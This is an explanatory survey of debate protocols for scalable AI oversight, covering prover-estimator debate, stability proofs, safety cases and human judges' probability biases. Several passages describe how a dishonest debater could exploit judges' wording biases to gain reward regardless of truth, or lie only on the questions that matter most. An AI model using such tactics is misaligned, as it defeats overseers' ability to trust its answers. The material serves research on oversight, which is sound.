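Pfau proposed a dataset that would test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge does not see, and the debaters argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking that a proof is correct doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural, much as researchers do when they choose what to try next. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

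Experiments so far provide little evidence about which arguments tolerate small errors. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a single-prover protocol with a related requirement, that the result stay the same when a certain share of judgments are wrong. Its experiments take a majority vote over small, random samples of pixels from images of handwritten digits. The 50 images were selected to meet this requirement, so the results show how the protocol performs on stable problems but not how common such problems are.

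Irving thought that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and requiring them to be right almost every time. Experimenters who aim only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Shallow debates are also a poor test of stability, because errors have few levels to grow over.

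### An empty box in a safety case

Which arguments tolerate small errors matters to any developer who wants to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing the company's research will not sabotage it. In the sketch, the system learns honesty through debate, and this training continues while the system is in use.

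Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each branch. This process is too large to run in practice. Training can make debate match it only approximately, so their safety case needs to claim that small changes in the probabilities would not change the outcome. They leave the evidence box for this stability claim blank because they don't yet know how to support it.

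Buhl and colleagues argue that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, since they expect the protocol to return no answer to unstable questions. But if a large share of the questions a company cares about are unstable, the system will be of little use. This could plausibly happen in research, where, as they note, research taste and plans may be hard to defend by deductive argument.

They suggest two ways forward. One is to design a protocol that aims for honesty instead of accuracy and might therefore not need stability. The other is to replace the ideal process with a more stable one, but the developer would then have to show that the replacement gives nearly the same answers. For a process built from majority votes, this would again mean showing that the evidence is independent.

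Buhl and colleagues wrote before the 2026 correction and didn't specify how small a change has to be. Under the revised definition, with a ρ of 4 and three levels, errors of 1/64 (about 1.6%) at the leaves are enough to remove any guarantee about the root.

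## Prover-estimator debate: rewarding consistency down the tree

Under the original debate rules, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to guess which step to attack. In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater can instead act as the estimator and express a small doubt about every step. The prover can then gain only by predicting whether one of those doubts is too large or too small.

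Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to someone reviewing a program. Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading the code, but they can see from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the code is so disorganized that even its author can't find the bugs, the reviewer can give every part a low probability of working, and the author can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

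### The rules

The organisers first fix d, the number of times the debaters will split a claim, and ρ, the largest instability they will allow for. Under the July 2026 rules, the debate then runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the root claim is true or false.
2. The estimator gives the root claim a probability. A random draw comes out "true" with that probability, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
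3. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
5. The estimator gives a joint distribution for the subclaims.
6. Another random draw picks one combination of truth values from that distribution, and the agreed procedure works out whether the parent claim is true in that case.
7. The prover gains if the result differs from the latest probability in the direction it predicted in step 3, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
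8. The prover picks one subclaim. The marginal probability of that subclaim becomes the latest estimate, and the debate returns to step 3.
9. At a leaf, the prover again says whether the estimate is too low or too high, and a human ruling replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. Rounds count down from d at the root to 0 at the leaf, and the reward in round k is:

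c × (v − p) / ρ^k

Here p is the estimator's latest probability for the claim. The value v is 1 if the claim comes out true in step 6 or in the human ruling, and 0 if it comes out false. The value c is 1 if the prover's prediction is "too low", −1 if it is "too high" and 0 if it is "about right".

For example, suppose ρ = 4 and d = 2, which gives the first round's reward a weight of 1/16, and the estimator gives the checkout claim a probability of 0.6. The prover says this is too low, and rests the claim on five tests, at least three of which have to be sound. If the estimator's joint distribution gives a 90% chance that at least three are sound, the draw makes the claim true 90% of the time, and the prover gains 0.4/16. The other 10% of the time, the prover loses 0.6/16. The prover's average gain is (0.9 − 0.6) × 1/16, or about 0.019.

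The prover has to predict the direction before it sees the joint distribution, which would reveal which way the estimator had contradicted itself. The random draw also means the procedure has to assess only one combination of truth values instead of all 2^q.

At the leaf, as a further safeguard, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the piece of evidence the human rules on. The evidence at different leaves therefore has to come from one consistent argument, much as Barnes and colleagues' debaters had to answer for an earlier copy of themselves.

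These rules never compute the root's probability from the leaves. The estimator gives its root probability before it sees any subclaims, and the human's ruling on one leaf doesn't change any probability higher in the tree. The later rounds only penalize stating probabilities that don't fit together. A single debate therefore produces a payoff instead of a verdict, and the payoff is only loosely related to the truth. People would use the prover's own answer, after training on many such payoffs has made honest answers earn the highest payoffs.

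### One hidden error among a hundred ranges

The ten-step argument that a large number is prime shows how the estimator defends itself. Both debaters know that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but not which one. Suppose the prover can split each range into ten smaller ones, and that the judge can have one of the resulting hundred small ranges searched. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the debate goes like this:

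| Stage | Weight | What the estimator says | Prover's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/64 | The number is prime with probability 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 | Exactly one range has a factor, with 0.1 for each | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1/4 | The chosen range has no factor with probability 0.9; each smaller range has one with probability 0.01 | 0 |
| Round 0 | 1 | The chosen small range has no factor with probability 0.99 | 0 |

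In round 2, every draw includes one false subclaim, so the root always comes out false, as the estimator said. In round 1, the estimate of 0.9 for the whole range is consistent with the estimates for its ten parts. At the leaf, a prover who says "too low" gains 0.01 in 99 out of 100 such debates and loses 0.99 in the other one. Saying "too high" reverses these gains and losses, so the prover averages zero either way.

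The estimator's errors are small in nearly every debate. Whichever subclaim the prover recurses on will probably be true, and the estimate for a true subclaim is off by only 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two. The prover can't tell in advance when the rare large error will occur.

This defence depends on the joint distribution. Suppose the estimator had given each range the same 0.9 but treated the ranges as independent. All ten would then come out true in 35% of draws, which contradicts the 0 for the root. The prover would gain 0.35/16 on average, or about 0.022, by saying "too low" in round 2. An honest prover can count on only 1/64, or about 0.016, as the next calculation shows, so lying would earn a higher expected reward.

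### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

An honest prover answers the root question correctly and calls the estimate "too low" for every true claim and "too high" for every false one. After each split, it picks the subclaim whose estimate is furthest from the truth. If the estimator is honest too, every estimate is right, so the prover receives the full starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) and nothing else.

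Suppose the root claim is true but the estimator gives it only 0.2, again with ρ = 4 and d = 2. The average starting reward falls from 1/64 to 0.2/64, which saves the estimator 0.0125. But its estimate is now off by 0.8, and it has to admit this sooner or later:

- If it gives accurate probabilities in round 2, the prover gains 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05.
- To avoid that, its joint distribution has to make the root false 80% of the time. The argument is stable with ρ = 4, so at least one subclaim must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.2. If the estimator then gives accurate probabilities in round 1, the prover gains 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05.
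- If it keeps up the lie in round 1, some leaf must be off by 0.05, and the human ruling gives the prover 0.05 × 1.

The estimator loses 0.05 wherever the lie ends, four times what it gained by lying. Later rounds have to weigh more because stability lets the estimator shrink its error by a factor of up to ρ with each level down. The weights therefore grow by the same factor. If every stage had a weight of 1, the estimator would gain 0.8 at the start and lose only 0.05 at the leaf.

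The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let e_k be the error in the estimate that round k tests. Stability limits the chance that the procedure gives the wrong answer for the parent to ρ × e_(k−1), so the prover's average reward in round k is at least:

(e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k / ρ^k − e_(k−1) / ρ^(k−1)

The amount subtracted in each round is the amount added in the next. Summing from round d down to round 1 leaves e_d/ρ^d − e_0, and the human ruling at the leaf adds e_0 back. With the average starting reward of (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), the total is:

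1/ρ^(d+1) + e_d × (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1))

Since ρ is at least 1, the second term can't be negative, so the honest prover gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. This guarantee is the completeness half of the main theorem. It requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and every step of its argument to be ρ-stable. If each condition fails on a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

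### Why a dishonest prover does not

Soundness is harder to prove, because the estimator may be unable to work out which subclaims are true. It didn't need to in the example, because its probabilities were as good as the truth for anything the prover could do with them. The proof formalizes this idea as indistinguishability.

A test takes a question, one combination of truth values for the subclaims, and the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Each test has two average outputs over many questions, one using the real truth values and one using truth values drawn from the estimator's distribution. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if the two averages differ by less than δ for every test in a given family. Here the family contains every test that someone could build from a few calls to the prover and a little extra computation.

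Suppose the prover has a habit of hiding the factor in the third range 20% of the time. A test that returns 1 whenever the third range contains a factor would average 0.2 on the real values and 0.1 on the estimator's draws, so it could tell them apart. An estimator that lowered its probability for the third range from 0.9 to 0.8 would pass that test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn such corrections into a construction:

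1. Start with an estimator that gives all 2^q combinations the same probability on every question.
2. Look for a test whose two averages differ by at least δ.
3. Shift probability towards the combinations that the test scores highly if the real values scored higher, or away from them if the real values scored lower. Then adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities again.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

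This is a form of gradient descent, so by a standard result it needs at most 9 × 2^q / δ² corrections, or 7,200 for three subclaims and δ = 0.1. The finished estimator only has to replay these corrections, which it can do by calling the prover, without knowing whether any subclaim is true.

The bound on the prover's payoff follows because the rewards are themselves tests of this kind. Replacing the drawn truth values with the real ones changes the average reward in a round by less than δ. With the real values, the reward depends on the gap between the truth about the parent and the estimator's previous probability for it, and the prover can't exploit that gap by more than δ either. The prover therefore gains less than 2δ per round. Only the starting reward remains, and it depends on how often the prover's answer is right:

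average payoff ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The leftover η is the sum of the small gains from all the rounds. This bound doesn't require stability and holds even if the prover obfuscates, so the prover can't make a wrong answer profitable by offering a fragile or intractable argument.

The drawback is the estimator's computation, which grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η², where n is the length of the question in bits. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, a prover that is right on 90% of questions has a payoff of at most 0.9/64 + η, or about 0.0141 + η, compared with 0.0156 for a prover that is always right. For honesty to have the higher payoff, η has to be below about 0.0016. With five subclaims per step, the computation is then about 256 billion × n, before a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

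That figure is an upper limit on what the estimator needs, and a trained model might manage with far less. It doesn't grow with the size of the prover, except that each call to a larger prover takes more compute. But the paper's claim that an honest estimator needs "comparable effort" is true only in the complexity-theory sense.

### What the payoffs mean for training

The honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls quickly with depth:

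| Stability of each step | ρ | After 3 levels | After 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 true subclaims are enough | 1.67 | 0.13 | 0.028 |
| Large majority vote, two thirds true | 4 | 0.0039 | 0.000061 |
| All 10 of 10 needed | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The payoff from a single leaf can be anywhere from -1 to 1, so in a deep debate the payoff difference between honesty and dishonesty is tiny by comparison. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. At ρ = 4, that is 64 debates for three levels and 4,096 for six. Noise could push these numbers much higher. If the payoff typically varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next, it takes about 650 debates to reduce the uncertainty in the average to 0.0039, and about 2.7 million to reduce it to 0.000061.

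A second theorem describes where training should end up. It assumes a Stackelberg game, in which the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then responds to it. If both come close enough to their best strategies, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε is 0.01.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the conditions allow at most one question in 25,600 on which the prover lacks a stable argument, and at most one in 25,600 on which it can't answer its own subclaims. They are this strict because a single bad question can lose the prover as much reward as it gains from honest answers on hundreds of good ones. The real requirement may be looser, because a prover that answers "about right" whenever it is unsure would avoid most of these losses.

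The prover's average payoff could also show whether training has worked. If it is close to 1/ρ^(d+1), the soundness bound implies that most of the answers are right. But the bound applies only when the estimator responds well to this particular prover. A poorly trained estimator could give a dishonest prover the same payoff, so interpreting the payoff requires knowing how good the estimator is.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They also suggest getting probabilities from a language model either by sampling its answer repeatedly or by reading the probability it assigns to the word "true".

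### Where the guarantees stop

Soundness holds on average over questions. On a particular question, the estimator may give 0.99 to a false leaf and lose heavily, and a prover may occasionally lie successfully without raising its average payoff. Even the 95% in the second theorem does not specify which 5% of answers are wrong. This gap is serious if a system can lie only on the questions that matter most, the danger UK AISI's agenda describes.

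The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody can run the construction, because each correction requires the truth values of the subclaims, and finding those could take exponential time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training, which learns from human rulings on a few leaves, finds an estimator about as good.

A related assumption is that both debaters know roughly the same things. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the example with a hundred small ranges, such a prover could steer the debate to the range that contains the factor and say that the estimator's 0.99 was too high. It would gain 0.99, more than 60 times the reward for honesty, by exposing an error in its own argument.

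The proof rules this out by letting the estimator run the prover. The estimator can then see which range the prover would pick and what it would say about it, and lower its probability for that range in advance. Geoffrey Irving replied to Gurkenglas that the estimator should be the same model as the prover or a similar one. He thought letting the estimator read the prover's reasoning or context would then keep the prover from hiding things. He expected the guarantee to fail if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

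Each step must also have few subclaims, which conflicts with the stability requirement because arguments become stable by having many redundant subclaims. A majority vote among 99 papers has a ρ of about 4, but for q = 99 the factor q × 2^(3q) in the complexity bound is above 10^90. A vote among five papers makes this factor far smaller, but few large questions can be settled by any three of five pieces of evidence.

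Finally, the estimator can gain by denying a true claim if the argument for it is too fragile. Suppose the large number really is prime, and the prover can defend this only by saying that none of the hundred small ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give the same probabilities as before: 0 for the root, 0.9 for the chosen range and 0.99 for the leaf. These are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average in the first two rounds and only 0.01 at the leaf. An honest estimator would have lost 1/64, or about 0.0156, so the dishonest one loses less.

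Organisers could prevent this by setting ρ to 10, which is the true ρ for a conjunction of ten. The starting reward would then be 0.001, and the estimator would lose 0.01 by denying the claim. But the prover's guaranteed payoff would also shrink to 0.001, a sixteenth of what it was, and training would need correspondingly more debates. A higher ρ therefore allows more true arguments to be accepted but slows learning.

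### Whether this solves the original problem

The protocol stops obfuscation from helping false claims, but some true claims still can't win. Beth Barnes and Jacob Pfau disagreed about how much this achieves. Pfau asked whether Barnes's doubt was about the estimator, since a proof that a small estimator exists might be too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes's main objection, made in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was that the protocol does not solve the examples she had used to introduce obfuscated arguments. She called the paper's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and believed that the authors would change it. The July 2026 revision kept the title, but its abstract claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem under certain stability assumptions.

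The two versions of the hundred-range argument support Barnes's objection. The prover gains 0.01 when the number is prime and, on average, nothing when it is composite and nobody can find the factor. The estimator gives the same probabilities in both debates, and the judge would get the same 0.01 difference by checking one of the hundred leaves at random. For arguments that need every step, the protocol is safe, but it separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones no faster than random checking.

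How much this matters depends on how often honest systems have to rely on such arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that obfuscation is rare in practice. She suspected that her earlier sketch of a way to build an obfuscated argument for any claim might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Pfau expected language models trained on checkable tasks to generalize usefully to less clear-cut questions anyway, so the practical value of debate would depend on how many resources it takes to make that generalization more reliable.

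### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou describe their June 2026 experiment on long texts as the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, both larger than the two debaters, replaced the human at the leaves, with a majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every cycle and the prover every fifth cycle, as the theory recommends.

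Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. Debaters with three and eight billion parameters did no better than those with one billion, and the largest took four days to train for 120 cycles.

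Guan and Hou attribute their result to a mismatch between incentives and training, but there may be a simpler explanation. The prover barely changed during training; a standard measure of its distance from its starting point stayed almost flat throughout. Because the prover hardly responded to the game's incentives, the result is weak evidence about the behavior those incentives would produce.

The rewards also differed from the protocol's. The leaf-checking models labelled every subclaim along the way, and the estimator learned to match these labels under the quadratic rule. The protocol has no labels above the leaves, and its estimator learns only from inconsistencies between levels and from the final ruling. The debates were shallow, and none of the questions had a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou say larger models might be a better test. They recommend first checking that the rulings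 at the leaves are reliable, then training the estimator alone on sensible subclaims until it is calibrated, and testing obfuscation only after joint training is stable.

Kenton and colleagues had more success with debate training, but they used a different game, in which a critic argued against the model's answers. It is still unknown whether a capable prover and estimator would reach the honest strategies that the theorems describe.

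### Doing without the estimator

The protocol by Li and colleagues has guarantees for every question and covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. In it, the opponent picks subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each could affect the parent. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed guarantees on average were the best one could hope for, but by October four of the six authors had this protocol.

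| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subclaim | The prover | The opponent, at random |
| Probabilities for subclaims | A joint distribution at every step | None |
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over questions | On every question |
| Honest opponent's strategy | Depends on the prover | The same against every prover |
| True claim with a stable argument | Prover averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) | Prover always wins |
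| False claim | Averages at most η | Prover loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d |

The fourth row matters most for training. The honest estimator has to adapt to whatever the prover does, so the two have to learn in a particular order. In the newer design, each side has one honest strategy that works whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. The opponent only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to see which subclaims the conclusion depends on. It doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or how likely they are to be. The newer design also doesn't require writing down a joint distribution, so an argument with 99 subclaims poses no special problem when the parent is a simple vote.

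*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) also drops the opponent, on the grounds that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. In its protocols, a single prover answers questions from a verifier, who checks a few of the human judgments that the prover relied on. If the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of all those judgments is wrong, the number of checks grows roughly as 1/ε. When some judgments depend on earlier ones, this is multiplied by the number of stages. The computation has to be fixed in advance, though, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go.

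This protocol can't handle fragile arguments either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol of this kind can handle every computation that uses outside judgments. When the result depends on all the judgments being right, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes a result more robust only to the extent that the people asked don't share a mistake.

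## What happens when the human judge is wrong

The debate theorems depend on a human's rulings at the leaves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat these rulings as defining what is correct. The theorems therefore show at most that debate reaches the answer the rulings imply, and that answer may be false.

Suppose the shop's tax table is out of date, but the judge mistakes an old notice for the latest one and rules that the dates match. That leaf then counts as true in the theorems. If the estimator gave it a probability of 0.05, a prover who says "too low" gains 0.95, although the estimator was right about the table. Over many debates, training teaches both systems to predict the judge's rulings, including the mistaken ones.

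The harm depends on the kind of mistake. Random errors differ between judges and between occasions, so repeating the judgment reduces them. If each of five judges independently gets a leaf wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Systematic bias pushes most judges the same way. If the old notice would fool anyone, five judges are no better than one. A judge's answers to related questions can also conflict. This incoherence can come from random error or from a bias that depends on wording, but a biased judge can also be perfectly coherent.

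Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees that hold when the human judge makes mistakes. In their protocol, one AI system defends a claim and a person checks details, such as whether a conference schedule meets a randomly chosen requirement. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass. If the probability that a check passes a false claim has a known limit, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is also limited, whatever the AI system does.

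The human judge's mistakes hurt true claims, because each check is another chance for a true claim to be wrongly rejected. If the AI system answers adequately 99% of the time and the person then checks correctly 98% of the time, a true claim has a probability of about 0.74 of passing ten checks.

Someone also has to supply the error limits, which must hold against every strategy the AI system might use. For a random choice among schedule entries, simple arithmetic gives such a limit. No similar calculation exists for a leaf written in ordinary language, where a system that has learned the judge's biases could raise the error rate far above its usual level.

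In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in AI training "strikingly under-examined". But psychologists have studied probability judgments for decades, and some of their best-known findings concern conjunctions and lists of possibilities, which also make up argument trees.

### Conjunctions, lists and missing branches

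In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked people which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is most common when the added detail makes a story more believable. A debater who presents several subclaims as one convincing story can therefore get a judge to give the whole story a higher probability than its weakest subclaim.

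People also overestimate the probability of conjunctions when there is no story. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred a bet on seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a bet on a single event with a 50% chance, although the first bet wins only about 48% of the time (0.9^7). Most people also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on at least one success in seven tries with a 10% chance each, which wins about 52% of the time.

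If judges rate whole arguments this way, they will overrate a root claim that depends on every subclaim and underrate one that needs only one of several. This is unfortunate for debate because arguments with redundant support tolerate small errors best.

Splitting a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, changes judgments too. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When the question listed the causes separately, people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. An opponent can use this effect by listing many specific ways a root claim could fail. Later experiments showed that unpacking can also lower an estimate if the listed examples are unusual, so a debater who wants a possibility to look remote can choose examples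 that are hard to imagine.

Judges also underestimate what a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several branches that had accounted for another 39%, so that figure should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

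In an argument tree, the support doubt should account for missing branches. A judge who sees subclaims about the basket function, the tax table and the transfer to the bank may give too little weight to an unlisted failure, such as sending each payment twice. The judge then sets the support doubt too low, which makes the root's probability too high.

### Biases that come from noise

Some of these biases could come from noise in an otherwise sensible process. In a model that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts published in 2014, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit. They misread each example with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

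P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. It also produces the unpacking effect, because each extra part adds another d to the total. Three parts therefore sum to 2d more than the whole, so a d of 0.075 would be enough to explain the gap between 58% and 73%.

The model can also explain some conjunction errors. If "A and B" is almost as likely as A, noise will sometimes put its rating above A's. With the same noise for both, this can't happen more than half the time, so the model needs extra noise for compound claims to explain the majority who get the Linda question wrong.

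Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a related model in 2020, in which people imagine a few cases and then move the result towards 50%, because a small sample is unreliable. Suppose someone imagines ten cases, finds that the claim holds in all of them, and adds one success and one failure as the adjustment. The estimate is then 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% would take about 100 such cases. If judges work this way, they will rarely have good reasons of their own for the 99% confidence that long honest arguments require.

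Pulling estimates towards 50% can make a true root look less likely in two ways. With a d of 0.05, leaves that are really 99% likely get an average estimate of 94%. If 30 such independent leaves must all be true for the root to be true, the product of their probabilities falls from 0.74 to 0.16. An opponent could also list ten mutually exclusive ways for the root to fail, each with a real probability of 1%. The judge would give each about 6%, for a total of 59% instead of 10%.

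| Bias | When it matters | Effect on the root |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating conjunctions | The judge rates a whole argument at once | Too high if it needs every subclaim |
| Underrating "at least one" | The judge rates redundant support at once | Too low |
| Overlooking missing branches | The judge estimates support doubt | Too high |
| Overrating small chances | An opponent lists many possible failures | Too low |
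| Underrating near-certain steps | Someone multiplies the judge's answers | Too low if it needs every subclaim |

Judges can underrate near-certain steps even though Michael and colleagues found overconfidence in their most confident judges. Noise can cause both errors, as Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994. Claims that deserve 99% get less than 99% on average. But the claims that get 95% include some weaker ones that noise has pushed up, so fewer than 95% of them are true. Correcting a judge's answers therefore requires knowing which claims a debater has selected. A correction based on ordinary questions could make the answers less accurate if the debater picks claims that the judge overrates.

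### Trapping the estimator between two rulings

Wording can also bias a human. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner described how a prover might exploit this. Suppose people always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. The estimator could try to predict these ratings, but they may be inconsistent with each other, and the prover writes and picks the subclaims. Steiner argued that the prover can therefore force the estimator either to disagree with the human or to contradict itself.

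For example, suppose the root claim is that the checkout code has an error rate of 2%. The prover can restate it in two ways:

- The code charges 98% of customers the right amount.
- The code charges 2% of customers the wrong amount.

Suppose the judge would call the positive version true and the negative version false, even though the two mean the same thing. Take a debate with one split and ρ = 4, so the consistency check has weight 1/4 and the leaf has weight 1. The estimator gives the root a probability of 0.5. The prover says "too low" and offers the positive version as the only subclaim.

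If the estimator gives that version a probability of 1 to match the judge, it contradicts its own estimate of 0.5 and the prover gains 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. If it stays at 0.5 to be consistent, the judge rules the leaf true and the prover gains 0.5. A higher estimate for the root doesn't help. If the estimator gives the root 0.9, the prover says "too high", offers the negative version and gains at least 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225.

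The prover can therefore gain at least 0.125 whatever the estimator does, twice the 1/16 that the rules guarantee an honest prover. It gains this whether its answer about the root was right or wrong, so the reward no longer favours honesty. The theorems don't rule this out because they assume that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the parent. If the judge's rulings define what is correct, no answer about the error rate fits both versions.

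One possible defence is to let the estimator show the judge the other wording before the ruling. Most judges would notice that "98% right" and "2% wrong" mean the same thing. They would be less likely to notice a conflict spread over several claims that are not simple rewordings of each other.

Geoffrey Irving's reply accepted that systematic bias is a serious problem. Like Buhl and colleagues, he treated debate as a shortcut for a full computation that asks a human about every branch. On this view, safety requires that the full computation stay safe under small changes, and that training produce one of these safe versions. Biased humans can make the full computation unsafe, and then even perfect training would not help. Irving thought a better protocol might still tolerate some kinds of bias. He was especially worried about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic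 that a new safety method will work.

### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to make debate tolerate some bias. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. If H(x) is the human's answer to question x, and μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is:

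P(H(x) is wrong, for x drawn from μ) ≤ ε

This ε differs from the one in the definition of stability, which limits the error in each subclaim's probability. Here the human can be completely wrong about a question, as long as such questions are rare.

In the protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace the human's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives the worst set of errors of that size.

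Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's argument needs all ten of its leaves to be true, Bob defeats it by overwriting one. If it needs a majority of 99 papers to support it and 66 do, he has to overwrite 17, so Alice wins. With ε at 0.2%, Bob could overwrite 20 answers and Alice would lose. Redundancy protects a true claim, as in the other protocols, but it now also protects against bias that affects many judges at once.

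Bob's rule must cover every possible question, so it is too large to write down. Irving suggests storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. When a question for the human arises, someone asks Cliff whether to reject the answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to the debate. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too often, the organisers test him on random questions from μ. If he rejects none of 3,000, they can be about 95% confident that his rejection rate is below 0.1%.

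The weakness of this design is that Cliff has to know in advance which answers anywhere in a large tree are worth rejecting. Irving considers building up the rule during the debate, but doesn't know how to do so when the same questions for the human come up in several branches. If the debaters have limited computing power, he expects the protocol could protect only against sets of errors that someone can describe efficiently.

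### Which questions ε refers to

The assumption also depends on the choice of μ, which could be the distribution of questions people normally receive or the distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters produce. A small ε on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe, because these two distributions can be very different. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but a debater learns to take half of its leaves from that 1%, half of the leaf rulings will be wrong.

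The distribution of questions the debaters produce is easier to observe, because organisers can record the questions that reach a leaf. But the organisers still have to assume that the human is right about nearly all of them, and more training could change which questions reach a leaf.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε experimentally, since many of the questions people would want to ask the human have no known right answer. Irving offered two partial solutions. Larger teams with more expertise and time could answer some of the questions again, which would give some information about ε if μ were known. This would reveal careless errors, but not mistakes that the experts also make. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This would show how much human error the developer can allow for,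 but not how much actually occurs. Irving admitted that this option was not ideal but expected developers to need it for many safety settings that make a system less capable.

Wei Dai also gave a reason to think that few arguments would survive Bob's changes. In his example, a perfect source of answers about which computer programs eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one program. If μ covers all programs evenly, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the source's help. The example assumes that Bob picks his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt with choosing ε but did not address this example. A narrower μ would limit Bob more, but someone would have to decide which questions belong in it.

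### What recent judges got right and wrong

Experiments since 2025 give some idea of how often judges err after a debate. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, 507 people took part in five experiments on ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser defended one statement, which was false half the time, and answered the judge's questions.

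*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison for 121 contested claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges were evenly split between people with mainstream views and sceptics. GPT-4o wrote the arguments with access to reference sources, and judges could question the debaters.

| Study and format | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
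|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
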